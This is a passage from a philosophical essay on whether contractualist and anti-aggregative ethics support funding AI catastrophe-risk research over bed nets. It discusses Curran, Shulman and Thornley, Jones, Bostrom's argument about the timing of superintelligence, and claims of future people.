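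Drug treatment also makes patients less likely to infect others, which seems to remove the conflict. *Harnessing the Prevention Benefits of Antiretroviral Therapy to Address HIV and Tuberculosis* cites a Vancouver study that took this effect into account and estimated the net benefit of expanding treatment at $900 million over thirty years. Frick thinks the ethical choice remains, because when drugs are scarce, giving them early to people who are still fairly well, partly to protect others, can leave sicker patients without them. Macklin and Cowan (2012) argue that when resources are limited, it would be unethical to divert antiretroviral drugs from treatment to prevention.

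### The volcano and the patient

Curran accepts that her argument reaches well beyond AI and very plausibly covers many present-day practices, including work to reduce the risk of natural disasters. In her chapter on future people, she tests this with the case of a volcano that has a 0.05 per cent chance of erupting and killing all 10 million people in a city. An engineering project would protect them all, but the money could instead save Donald, who has a fatal illness.

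The project saves 5,000 lives in expectation. Each resident gains a 1 in 2,000 chance of being saved, which is slightly less than the average net recipient gains. The residents' fates are perfectly correlated, so their claims are just as weak on the ex post view, and both views favour Donald. Curran thinks this conclusion is hard for the contractualist to accept, because governments seem obliged to deal with such risks even at some cost to people like Donald. She offers two ways to avoid it, both of which depend on the ex post view.

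One defence is to assess a whole programme of disaster prevention. A single project will almost certainly save nobody, but a large programme will probably save someone. With the volcano's odds, 100 projects protecting different cities would have about a 5 per cent chance of saving at least one city, 1,000 projects would have a 39 per cent chance, and 6,000 would have a 95 per cent chance. With 6,000 projects, the residents' claims are nearly as strong as those of the patients whom the programme leaves untreated. Floods and earthquakes are much more common than such eruptions, so protecting against them would take far fewer projects. Curran thinks that catastrophe prevention can't use the same defence because it would take an impractical number of projects. At one chance in two million each, as in Arthur's case, it would take about six million.

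Curran raises two problems with this defence. The first is that a programme with a 70 per cent chance of saving lives seems well worth considering, but a non-aggregative view rejects it because a claim discounted by 30 per cent is weaker than Donald's. Partial aggregation solves this problem, since a claim at 70 per cent of full strength is relevant to his. The second is that we could justify a good programme that includes a useless project, as long as the project doesn't stop the programme from saving lives or use money to which others have equally strong claims.

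Her other response concerns why the chance of saving anyone is so low. An evacuation plan will probably work if the volcano erupts. The doubt is whether it will erupt in the period we are considering, so the chance that the plan saves someone rises if we consider a longer period. With attempts to shape the far future, she thinks the doubt is whether our efforts will do any good, and considering a longer period doesn't reduce that doubt.

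This distinction is sensible, but it doesn't separate natural disasters from existential risks. An asteroid large enough to cause extinction will hit the Earth eventually, and a reliable, maintained defence would save people when it did. The defence is unlikely to save anyone this century because such asteroids are rare, as with the volcano. Curran lists asteroids among the risks that longtermists worry about, yet by her own test a proven defence against them belongs in the same category as evacuation plans.

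### Reductio or revision?

This objection comes close to reducing the strict ex ante view to absurdity, and the view can't use either of Curran's ways of avoiding it. The view could legitimately add up what one resident gains from many different measures, because that involves nobody else's claims, but she would need 200 measures as good as the volcano project before her combined claim reached even a tenth of Donald's. Someone like Donald is nearly always waiting for treatment, so a health ministry that followed the view strictly would fund vaccines and safer roads only after paying for every effective rescue. Appealing to Frick's reasons of wellbeing can prevent this, but those reasons may then support work on AI as well.

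On a partially aggregative ex post view, the revision is much smaller. Vaccination and road safety deal with largely independent risks, and we can be nearly sure that large programmes will save many people, whose claims count even against Donald's. The same is true of protection against common disasters. Protection against rare events that kill everyone or no one, such as the single volcano, loses out to saving Donald, though even this depends on how many projects we assess together. That still counts against the view, since many people think that a city of 10 million should come before Donald whether or not there are thousands of other cities to protect.

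An opponent of AI safety spending who adopts this view can therefore still support most public health measures. Her objection has to rest on the facts that one donation changes the odds very little and that nobody knows which AI research will work. If researchers found a safeguard that reliably prevented an AI catastrophe, installing it would be like preparing the evacuation plan, and she would have much less reason to object.

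## Does a cost-benefit case for people alive today escape the objection?

A driver who pays $10 for crash barriers that are worth more than $10 to her has no complaint, however slightly they lower her risk. Shulman and Thornley make much the same argument about catastrophes. They think the US government should spend far more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters because the benefits to Americans alive today would exceed the cost, even if future generations don't matter. If the people who pay are also the people who benefit, the case for spending doesn't seem to require adding up different people's claims.

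### What a small risk is worth

The argument relies on the value of a statistical life, which is the total a group of people would pay for small cuts in risk that save one life on average. Suppose 10,000 people each face an extra one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, and each would pay $1,420 to remove it. Removing it would save one of them on average, and together they would pay $14.2 million, the US Department of Transportation's current figure for analyses with a base year of 2025.

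Economists get such figures by asking people what they would pay or by observing their choices, such as buying smoke alarms and bike helmets or taking dangerous work, like servicing nuclear reactors, for higher wages. If one of two otherwise identical jobs carries an extra one-in-10,000 risk of death each year and pays $1,420 more, the wage gap implies the same $14.2 million. According to Shulman and Thornley, American agencies rely mainly on wages and European ones on surveys. The official figure rises with prices and real incomes. It was $9.6 million for 2015 in the US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016).

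The $14.2 million figure applies to small changes in risk. It doesn't measure what a particular person's life is worth, since hardly anyone could pay that much to escape certain death. If a policy lowered the risk of death for each of 340 million Americans by one in 10,000, it would be worth $1,420 to the average person and about $483 billion to the country, and it would save 34,000 lives in expectation. A contractualist doesn't object to the $1,420, because it reflects a tradeoff between one person's money and her own safety, but the $483 billion is a sum across people.

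### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10 per cent for an AI catastrophe, 3 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 17 per cent, or 1.85 per cent per decade if spread evenly. They count only catastrophes that kill at least five billion people, out of a world population of at most nine billion. An American's chance of dying in one in the next decade is therefore at least five-ninths of 1.85 per cent, or about 1 per cent, which is roughly ten times her risk of dying in a car accident.

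Their programme would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, or about $1,210 per American. The table shows the programme's estimated benefits on their most cautious assumptions and on more moderate ones.

| | Cautious | Moderate |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the chance of catastrophe this decade | 0.1 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Cut in each American's risk of death | About 1 in 1,800 | About 1 in 360 |
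| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Annual discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Total value to Americans | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Value per American | About $1,960 | About $24,400 |

Some of the benefit goes to Americans who aren't born yet. Shulman and Thornley calculate that people alive now would receive about 80 per cent of the life-years saved, worth $517 billion in the cautious case, or nearly $1,570 each. That still exceeds the cost. Replacing the $7 million figure with the Department of Transportation's current one would double every value in the cautious column.

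The weak point is still the estimated cut in risk. In the cautious case, the programme pays for itself only if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by at least about 0.06 percentage points, which leaves little room for error. Nearly $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemised spending is for biosecurity. There is separate evidence for that part, because pandemics as bad as COVID-19 happen about once a century and COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, but there is no such record for AI.

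The AI part, which is at most $10 billion, could still pass on its own. It would cost each American about $29. At $14.2 million per statistical life, that is a fair price for lowering her risk of death by one in 480,000, or by one in 245,000 if the benefit comes after ten years and she discounts it at 7 per cent. If her risk of dying in an AI catastrophe is 1 per cent, removing one two-thousandth of that risk would be more than enough to justify the cost.

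### Does anyone lose out?

On the cautious figures, the average American gives up $1,210 and gets protection worth about $1,960 to her, so she has no more complaint than the driver. The ex post view gives the same result. In 999 of every 1,000 ways the decade could go, people would end up poorer with no catastrophe averted, but each person's claim against death, even heavily discounted, is stronger than her claim against paying.

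But taxpayers differ from the average. A woman of 90 has fewer years to lose, and someone on a low income may need the $1,210 more than the protection. A taxpayer who values the protection at only half the average, $980, would be $230 worse off under an equal tax. A tax in proportion to income would solve much of this problem, because richer people would also be willing to pay more to avoid the same risk. Where it doesn't, the answer on the strict ex ante view depends on whether losing $230 matters more to that taxpayer than the protection matters to anyone else. It probably doesn't for most people, but it could for someone very poor.

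Cost-benefit analysis tests only whether total benefits exceed total costs, whoever receives them. A new road worth $1 each to 15 million drivers would pass the test even if building it was certain to kill one worker, provided the analyst valued his life at $14.2 million. This case has the same structure as Jones and the football fans, and the method gives the answer Scanlon rejects. An opponent of aggregation can accept Shulman and Thornley's programme because almost everyone who pays for it stands to gain, which passing a cost-benefit test doesn't guarantee.

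The source of the money also matters. If the government took the $400 billion from hospitals, patients who lost their treatment would have far stronger claims than anyone the programme protects. Shulman and Thornley reject a policy based on the overwhelming importance of future generations partly because it would require cuts to medical care and Social Security, which voters would never accept. They think their own programme would not heavily burden anyone alive today. That is plausible if taxpayers fund it with money they would otherwise spend on themselves.

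### Worth buying for ourselves, or more urgent than aid?

The same $400 billion could also be spent abroad. A child who needs a bednet can object that Americans are buying a one-in-1,800 cut in their own risk when a few dollars would cut hers by more. But if taxpayers would otherwise have spent the money on cars and holidays, she has the same objection to those. Her claim is on their wealth, whatever they buy with it, and she gains slightly more if they buy protection from a catastrophe that threatens her too. So the taxpayers can defend the programme to anyone who accepts their ordinary spending, but not if it uses money they already owe to the poor.

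A donor choosing between charities is in that second position, because she has already decided to give the money away. The argument from self-interest doesn't help her either. Suppose again that $1 billion lowers everyone's risk by one in 10,000. Her gift of $1 million then lowers her own risk by one in ten million, which is worth $1.42 to her, while the same gift is worth $483 million to the country. Shulman and Thornley describe this as a collective action problem, in which many people would benefit from a safer world but few would benefit from working for one. That is a good reason to tax people for protection, but a donor who pays for it voluntarily gives nearly all the benefit to others and has to justify that choice to the people she could have helped instead.

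The two questions can have very different answers. Across 8.2 billion people, a one-in-10,000 cut in risk saves 820,000 lives in expectation. At $5,000 per life, bed nets would save as many for $4.1 billion. At any price between $4.1 billion and $483 billion, the reduction is worth buying for Americans, but even a utilitarian who counts only present lives would do more good with nets. Below $4.1 billion, the utilitarian would fund the research instead, and the dispute about aggregation arises again.

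A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) makes a similar point about prices. If American agencies value a life at $10 million and effective charities save one for about $5,000, the charities are 2,000 times cheaper. The ratio shows that health spending saves many more lives per dollar abroad, but it can't measure the strength of anyone's claim. Someone who earns $1,000 a year could not pay $1,420 to lower her risk by one in 10,000, but her life matters no less to her. Willingness to pay can help us compare safety and money within one person's life, but using it to compare people gives the rich stronger claims simply because they are rich.

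Shulman and Thornley do think governments should consider more than self-interest. They note that the Biden administration counted harm to foreigners when it estimated the cost of carbon emissions, and they propose counting what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments. They apply this idea mainly to refuges that would help humanity recover from a disaster, and calculate that $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion. If Americans were willing to pay the same for children with malaria, that sum would save 330,000 of them a year at $5,000 each. But a contractualist would say that what we owe a child doesn't depend on how much we are willing to pay.

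### How much would a selfish society spend on AI safety?

The economist Charles Jones also sets aside future generations, and he thinks the danger from AI could justify spending 5 per cent of GDP a year. He multiplies a $10 million value of life by a 1 per cent risk to get $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. He compares this with COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

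His model has one representative person, who divides her income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. The ratio of the second to the first should equal three things multiplied together:

- how strongly the risk responds to spending, meaning the percentage by which it falls when spending rises by 1 per cent;
- the size of the risk;
- the value of her remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

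Jones suggests 0.01, 1 per cent and 180 as cautious figures, which gives 1.8 per cent. His full baseline is more generous, assuming a 1 per cent risk of which spending could eliminate up to half, and a whole year's GDP would eliminate a quarter. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for a decade. When he ran the model ten million times with different assumptions, the average was 8.1 per cent, but in a third of the runs the best amount was zero, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

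Even 1 per cent of GDP would be nearly $300 billion a year, whereas Shulman and Thornley propose about $1 billion a year for AI. They and Jones agree that present people's interests justify more spending, so the difference comes mainly from how much they think spending can reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley add up the costs of specific proposals and expect returns to fall steeply after the best ones. Jones assumes a rate at which spending reduces risk, and nobody has measured that rate.

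His $100,000 also applies the value of a statistical life to a larger risk than the small ones it is estimated from. People can't pay more than they have, so they will pay less per unit of safety as the risk gets larger. But in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner suggest that people may accept a risk to their own lives more readily than an equal risk of human extinction, because a species can recover from individual deaths through reproduction. If so, wages for dangerous jobs understate what people would pay to prevent extinction, though some of the difference may reflect concern for future generations.

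### Would present people want AI delayed?

Spending money is only one way to reduce the risk. Governments could also slow AI development, but people's interests differ on whether they should. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only people who already exist and concludes that they should accept a surprisingly high risk.

He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a safe superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. If people then kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for another 1,400 years on average, compared with about 40 now. Launching immediately rather than never increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance that everyone dies. This holds for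 any *x* below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only twenty years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers make the system safer. In most of his models the best delay is at most a few years, and the most useful time to pause is after developers can build the system but before they deploy it fully. He stresses that no particular policy follows, since a badly designed pause could make things worse.

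His life expectancies are averages, and an opponent of aggregation will ask who gains and who loses. Suppose that launching now has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, that waiting five years would cut this to 10 per cent, and that anyone alive when a launch succeeds will be cured. A woman who will die within five years has an 80 per cent chance of being cured if we launch now and none if we wait. For someone sure to live through the delay, waiting raises the chance from 80 per cent to 90.

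At the current rate, about 310 million people will die during the five-year wait. Waiting means that, in expectation, about 250 million fewer of them survive and about 790 million more of the other 7.9 billion people do, so someone who adds up claims would wait. But the dying woman's claim is eight times as strong as a healthy person's, so a strict non-aggregative view favours launching now for her sake. This view seemed to neglect catastrophes, and here it supports doubling the risk of extinction.

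Contractualists can resist this because launching endangers billions of people, which is harder to justify than failing to save someone. Partial aggregation also avoids the result, at least on the sacrifice test. Nobody has to accept an extra 10 per cent risk of death to save a stranger, so the healthy people's claims count, and together they outweigh the stronger claim. But the case is uncomfortable for anyone who thinks that the strongest claim always takes priority.

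Bostrom discusses such conflicts. He says that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, and that giving priority to the worst off would shorten the best delay further. He also notes that his measure of risk could stand for the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, his model treats a 50 per cent chance that everyone dies the same as a certainty that half of us will. The two are also equivalent on the ex ante view if the victims are chosen at random. On the ex post view, the second case is more objectionable because someone is certain to be killed.

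Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter defends its approach as one component of a more plausible view, or one group in a "moral parliament", and accepts that people also care about their children and about the world not ending. On that reading, Bostrom is studying the same limited set of interests as Shulman and Thornley.

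The dying woman and the healthy can also agree to fund research that makes a launch safer without postponing it, since it helps them both and avoids the conflict that delay creates. But even if Bostrom's optimism is justified, such research doesn't take priority over bed nets. If survivors can expect another 1,400 years, a child who escapes malaria also has much more to gain, and a net still improves her chance of living that long by far more than a million dollars of research does.

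## Can contractualism count the loss of humanity's future?

Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, as Shulman and Thornley do in their main calculation. Longtermists think this omits most of what extinction would destroy. Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. As Moreno (2022) recounts in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, Parfit thought the difference in badness between the two wars was vastly larger than the difference between peace and the smaller war. Humanity could recover from the smaller war, but the larger one would end a future that might have been astronomically large.

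Counting only the people now alive gives the opposite result. Of 8.2 billion people, the smaller war would kill about 8.1 billion, and the larger one 82 million more.

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) distinguishes equivalence views from further-loss views. On an equivalence view, extinction is only as bad as the way it comes about, so an AI catastrophe would be bad only because of the deaths and suffering it caused. On a further-loss view, the absence of later generations is an additional loss. Contractualists seem bound to hold an equivalence view, since people who never live can't object to anything.

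### Can people who don't exist yet have claims?

Our choices will affect how well future people live, which seems to give them claims on us. But our choices also affect who those people are. Suppose a government can either conserve a country's farmland or use it up. The two policies lead people to meet, marry and conceive at different times, so after two centuries nobody alive under one policy would have existed under the other. Someone in the depleted country has a hard life that is still worth living. She can't say that the government made her worse off, because she would never have existed if it had conserved the land. This is the non-identity problem. If a claim depends on the difference an act makes to one person's life, she seems to have no claim against the government.

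Extinction raises the harder question of whether anyone could have a claim to exist. In her chapter on future people, Curran grants them claims like ours and sets both problems aside, assuming that our choices don't change how many people there will be. Her verdict therefore covers projects that would improve future lives, but doesn't settle whether it matters that future people exist.

Fischer and his co-author at Rethink Priorities also grant claims to possible people, whom they treat as objects that merely lack the property of existence. But they give these claims almost no weight, because a couple could have about 700,000 trillion different children and any particular one is very unlikely to exist. The odds get worse with each generation. A particular grandchild of people now living can exist only if both of her parents do, which puts her chance below one in 10<sup>53</sup> even if the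 right people meet. Her claim would be that weak even if extinction were otherwise certain and a donation were sure to prevent it.

This reasoning dismisses claims that it shouldn't. If we buried waste that was sure to poison a village in 2200, each possible villager would have only a tiny chance of being one of the victims, so by this reasoning none would have more than a negligible claim against us.

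Curran cites a possible solution from the contractualist Rahul Kumar, who proposes in *Who Can Be Wronged?* (2003) that claims attach to standpoints, or types of person, rather than to particular people. This fits Scanlon's test, which already asks what reasons anyone in a given position would have. A mother, for example, owes certain care to her child, whichever child she has. Suppose she conceives while taking a drug that will disable the baby, although she could have waited a month and had a different, healthy one. The child can object that her mother disregarded what any child may expect of a parent, without having to argue that waiting would have made her better off.

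On this view, whoever lives in the village in 2200 has a strong claim against the waste, and neither the non-identity problem nor Fischer's numbers weaken it. The same would be true of people living under a permanent AI dictatorship. But a standpoint gives rise to a claim only if somebody occupies it, so if humanity dies out in 2050, there will be no first child of 2100 whom we could have wronged.

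Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, find nothing in contractualism that rules out an "existential" claim, a claim to come into existence. If they are right, contractualists need to know how strong such a claim would be. Heikkinen finds it plausible that existence benefits a person, but less than escaping extreme poverty does. A longtermist could reply that eighty years of life is a larger benefit than the fifty years a child gains by surviving malaria.

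The answer makes little difference to a small donor. At the price assumed earlier, spending $1 million on AI research raises the chance that there will be a first child of 2100 by one in ten million. Even if that child's claim to exist were as strong as a claim against death, the average bednet recipient's claim would be nearly 7,000 times stronger once both were discounted by probability.

If possible people had strong claims to be brought into existence, it would also follow that couples who decide against children usually wrong the child they never have. Their decision makes it almost certain that their first child will never exist, so that child's claim would hardly need discounting for improbability. Their reasons for staying childless are seldom as weighty as a whole life. Few contractualists will want to accept this conclusion.

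Denying existential claims also creates a problem. Most people think that someone whose life would be nothing but agony has a claim not to be born. If so, and if happy people have no claim to be born, then a single miserable future life seems to count against humanity's survival, while no number of happy ones counts in its favour. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, denies that this asymmetry implies anti-natalism, the view that people should stop having children. Contractualists can add that living people have claims to go on living and to have families, but those who think the strongest claim always wins can't easily put these ahead of a claim against a life of agony.

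### What can contractualists still do for the far future?

If we grant future people ordinary claims, Curran thinks the ex ante contractualist should look for what she calls "sure thing" interventions, which we can be fairly confident will help future people. Examples are leaving money in trust and bringing progress forward, for instance by funding research, public health or literacy. She doubts that bringing progress forward can compete with present needs, because reliable projects tend to give each person only a little. If living standards rise by 2 per cent a year, a five-year head start makes people at any later date about 10 per cent richer. The total benefit over many centuries is enormous, but no one gains anything comparable to having their life saved as a child.

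The ex post contractualist can support more, but only projects that make a large difference to the probability of the outcome. Curran considers it an advantage that this condition excludes Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of it outweighs the loss. But she notes that it also excludes attempts to remove a risk that is already very low, and attempts to make a very likely good future slightly likelier. The weak claims behind such projects would still justify funding them if no stronger claim competed for the money, but a donor who could save a life instead always faces a stronger claim.

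### Reasons that don't depend on future people

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns asks what a contractualist can object to in human extinction, and considers four reasons:

1. Millions of people would never get the chance to live.
2. Civilisation and rational beings would disappear.
3. People alive at the time would suffer or die.
4. Living through it would be traumatic.

She argues that a contractualist can accept only the third and fourth reasons. The first concerns people who would never exist, and the second is not a reason any individual has on her own behalf. It seems to follow that if everyone freely stopped having children and nobody minded, the resulting extinction would wrong no one. Beard and Kaczmarek point out that she and Frick both assume that nonexistence can't harm anyone.

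The two reasons she admits are ordinary claims against death and against trauma. The earlier comparisons already include the claim against death. The claims against trauma are weaker and matter mainly when extinction is slow, as it would be if everyone became infertile. If an AI killed everybody within hours, nobody would be left to grieve. So on her account, the end of humanity adds very little to the deaths themselves.

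In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), Frick compares two accounts of why we should keep humanity going. The first is that we have reason to maximise the number of happy lives. The second, which he prefers, is that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable in itself and not just for the happiness it contains. On this view, sustaining humanity is the appropriate response to its value, much as preserving a great work of art is.

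The happy-lives account conflicts with the intuition of neutrality, the common thought that adding a happy person to the world is in itself neither good nor bad. Frick also discusses John Broome's objection that neutrality is "greedy". If a policy injures some people and also adds new ones, the neutral addition can cancel out the injury, so we can no longer say that the policy made things worse. Frick's preferred account does not have to count extra lives as extra value, so his case for preserving humanity need not become stronger when the estimated number of future people rises from billions to trillions.

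Frick's reason is impersonal, so it is no one's claim and can't be grounds for rejecting a principle under Scanlon's test. It might still affect what a donor should do all things considered, because Scanlon's theory covers only what we owe to each other. The weight of this reason is hard to judge. Suppose we measure humanity's final value in lives, separately from the lives extinction would take. A million dollars of research lowers the risk by one in ten million, so that value would have to equal two billion lives to match the 200 people the nets would save. Hardly anyone would let a stranger die to save a painting, but governments protect endangered species with money that could save patients, so people don't treat impersonal values as negligible.

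How much humanity's survival matters on this account also depends on what humanity is. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, finds no clear agreement on what the word means, and argues that whether and how we should prevent extinction often depends on the meaning we adopt. AI systems that replaced us could not carry on humanity's value if it lies in our biological species, but perhaps they could if it lies in reasoning and culture, in which case the further loss would be smaller.

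Samuel Scheffler finds a reason to care about humanity's survival in the lives of people who are already alive. He imagines that you will live out a normal life but know that the Earth will be destroyed soon after your death. He expects this knowledge to make much of what people do seem pointless, such as searching for a cure that will take decades to find. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he concludes that humanity's survival matters more to us than our own in one specific sense, because the imminent end of the species would do far more than the prospect of our own deaths to undermine our ability to value other things and to lead lives that seem worthwhile.

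This concerns how a living person's own life goes, so a contractualist can count the loss of successors as a harm to each of us, in addition to death. The resulting claim is still weak against a dying person's, since losing faith in your projects is surely less bad than losing your life. Even if it were just as bad and nobody escaped it, everyone's claim to AI research would only double, and the average net recipient's claim would still be more than 3,000 times as strong. The harm may also depend on people seeing the end coming, in which case a sudden catastrophe would cause almost none of it. Scheffler could answer that the researcher's work loses its point whether or not she finds out, but that concerns the value of her work, and it is less clear how much it affects her well-being.

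The philosopher Toby Handfield agrees that the main reasons for prolonging the species come from the attachments and projects of particular people, who on his account are the last few generations. He thinks any impartial reasons will probably reverse with time and favour a quicker extinction, so our descendants may face a tragic conflict between the two kinds of reason. Someone who relies on such attachments has good reason to care about the next few generations, but much less reason to think that the loss of trillions of later people makes extinction worse.

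### Do moral limits give way when enough is at stake?

Greaves and MacAskill think they can reach a longtermist conclusion without settling whether future people have claims. Heikkinen separates two things they want to show. Axiological longtermism is the view that in a wide class of decisions, the best option is among those that are best for the very long run. Deontic longtermism is the view that we ought to choose such an option. They get from one to the other like this:

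1. Because the future is so vast, the option that is best for it is usually better overall by an enormous margin.
2. When the stakes are that high, the ordinary non-consequentialist limits on doing what is best lose their force.
3. So in these decisions we ought to do what is best for the far future.

The second step looks plausible in cases like the lie to the murderer, where nobody on the losing side has a stronger claim than the people who benefit. Heikkinen contrasts these with a choice between saving one person's life and ensuring that nobody in the history of the universe ever breaks a nail. The broken nails might add up to overwhelming harm, but an opponent of aggregation will not let the person die to prevent it. The second step assumes that only the size of the total matters, which anti-aggregative views deny.

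Lisa's choice between saving one life and setting up a foundation for minor ailments shows how this applies to money. Heikkinen thinks a longtermist must choose the foundation. He suggests that humanity's survival may be like the foundation, because it would reliably provide a very large number of moderate benefits over a very long time. If existence benefits a person less than escaping poverty does, then preventing extinction instead of relieving poverty puts smaller benefits for many people ahead of a larger benefit for a few.

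The comparison fits future people better than present ones, because extinction would kill everyone now alive, and death is nothing like a minor ailment. But possible future people make up nearly all of the stakes on which Greaves and MacAskill rely, and if each of them would miss only a moderate benefit, they resemble Lisa's patients. A longtermist who thinks existence is as great a benefit as rescue from death can reject the comparison, and Heikkinen then has to appeal to probability. In his example, another donor, Sarah, can either give cash to about a thousand extremely poor households or fund AI research that has a very small chance of helping an extremely large number of future people. On the ex ante view he favours, Sarah should give the cash.

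Greaves and MacAskill reply that ignoring small benefits would excuse far too much. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, or a citizen deciding whether to vote, could expect to make only a tiny difference to any other person, yet surely at least some of these people were obliged to act. Heikkinen answers that small benefits can matter a great deal when nothing weightier competes with them, but that someone who could vote only by leaving a person to die should save the person. He also thinks the examples raise a separate problem of how to add up the efforts of many agents. Utilitarians face it too, because adding the effects of one person's act across everyone affected doesn't explain why a single vote matters.

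Longtermists could also rely only on the axiological claim, since people who want to do as much good as possible may not care whether doing so is obligatory. Heikkinen warns that if a deontic anti-aggregative view is correct, funding the research may be wrong even if it would produce the best outcome. He considers limiting longtermism to cases where future people's claims are about as strong as the strongest present ones, which might shift its focus to preventing extreme suffering. He thinks this would leave longtermists with few real projects, and advises them to argue against anti-aggregative views directly.

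### What does strict non-aggregation leave?

Moreno starts from a more radical view than Heikkinen's. Taurek would toss a coin to decide between saving one person and saving several. He denied that five deaths are worse than one, because there is nobody for whom they are worse. The German philosopher Weyma Lübbe defends the coin toss because it gives everyone a 50 per cent chance, the highest that all can have equally.

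On such a view, killing more people does not make a catastrophe worse, and Moreno admits that this is hard to believe. Part of her answer, like Otsuka's, is that a policy of saving the greater number can be in everyone's interest beforehand. She doesn't think the same reasoning extends to future generations, because people living now already know they belong to the present and would be agreeing to a policy that neglects them.

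Moreno argues, surprisingly, that strict non-aggregation at first seems to favour the far future. If a donor should look for the strongest individual claim, it matters who could gain the most and who is worst off. Most people who will ever live are probably still to come, so the person with the worst life is probably among them. The number of future people counts here only as evidence of where the strongest claim is likely to be.

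This seems to support improving the future rather than ensuring there is one. The person with the worst life will exist only if humanity survives, so her claim is a reason to prevent her suffering, not to prevent extinction.

Moreno then accounts for our chance of success, which the argument so far ignores. On the ex ante view, our influence on any one person in the far future is so uncertain that present people have the stronger claims. On the ex post view, the result depends, as it did for Curran, on whether the risks are independent. If we lower the chance that a ship with 1,000 people aboard sinks by 0.1 percentage points, we have a 0.1 per cent chance of saving anyone. If we lower 1,000 patients' independent risks of death by the same amount, we have a more than 60 per cent chance of saving at least one.

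Large numbers can therefore strengthen the case for helping future people even on a view that doesn't add up their claims. If we can either spare one person moderate pain or give each of 100,000 people a separate one-in-a-hundred chance of escaping intense pain, somebody in the large group will almost certainly gain more than the one person would have. Moreno thinks extinction and misaligned AI are like the ship, because they affect all later generations at once. Climate change harms different people in different ways, but she argues that longtermists can't use this, because their case rests on the people who would never exist.

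She tentatively concludes that strict non-aggregation supports a near- to medium-term focus. There may be a "sweet spot" in the next few centuries, when there will be many more people than there are now and we can still influence their lives with some reliability. Efforts to prevent extinction also qualify if they are likely enough to succeed.

Moreno leaves open whether weaker claims should lose outright or get a smaller chance in a weighted lottery. If a donor with $1 million held such a lottery between nets and AI research, weighted by the strongest claim on each side, the research would have less than a 1 in 6,000 chance of winning.

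## Does contractualism govern a donor's choice among charities at all?

Scanlon's theory covers only the part of morality that concerns what we owe to each other. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026), which proposes using the theory in chatbots and social robots, calls this part "morality in the narrow sense". Cruelty to animals may be wrong for some other reason, and so may indifference to humanity's survival. The comparisons so far have treated a donor as if she had to satisfy the strongest claim on her money. But if she doesn't owe strangers the money, it isn't obvious that their claims should decide where she sends it.

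### Rescue and helpfulness

Scanlon's book contains two principles about helping people. The Rescue Principle requires us to save a person from a very bad fate when doing so would cost us little, or even a moderate amount. What we have already given up for others counts, so the principle doesn't demand unlimited sacrifice. The principle of helpfulness covers favours that require almost no sacrifice. If I realise while talking to someone that I know something that would save her years of work, it would be wrong to keep quiet out of indifference. Since a substantial donation is a larger sacrifice than that, a donor mainly has to consider the Rescue Principle.

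Wenar (2003), in *What we owe to distant others*, applies contractualism to global poverty and finds two opposing objections. Poor people can object to a principle that leaves them badly off if another principle would leave nobody that badly off. Rich people can object to a principle that demands a large sacrifice for a small gain. A rich man should therefore give something to a destitute family at his door, but he need not give up his fortune if that would bring them only one more penny. Between these extremes, Wenar thinks contractualism gives no guidance. Thomas Nagel suggests that people could reasonably refuse to abandon most of the substance of their lives, even to save the starving, but Wenar points out that this doesn't settle whether rich Americans must give away half their wealth.

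The donor's own sacrifice matters much more for AI research than for nets. On the illustrative figures, $3.33 spent on nets lowers one person's risk of death by one in 1,500. An American who valued her own safety at the official rate would pay about $9,500 for the same reduction, so she can hardly object that $3.33 is too much to give. At that rate, the added safety she gets from a $1 million gift to AI research is worth only $1.42. If different people's claims can't be added together, nobody can reasonably demand that an ordinary donor give up $1 million for so small a benefit to each person. She would not be required to give the money to AI research even if everyone already had a net. The very richest may be an exception, since $1 million is the same share of a $100 billion fortune as $2 is of $200,000.

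Perhaps strangers have no claim on any particular donor, only on everyone able to help, as a group. Each of us would then have to do a fair share, with at most a weaker reason to do more when others don't do theirs. This view is more favorable to funding AI research. If the richest tenth of humanity shared the $6.7 billion needed to protect everyone as well as a net protects its average recipient, each would pay about $8 and get the same protection. It would be hard to object to that. But if only one donor pays, her $8 lowers each person's risk by less than one in a trillion, whereas the same $8 would buy nets for two people whatever others do.

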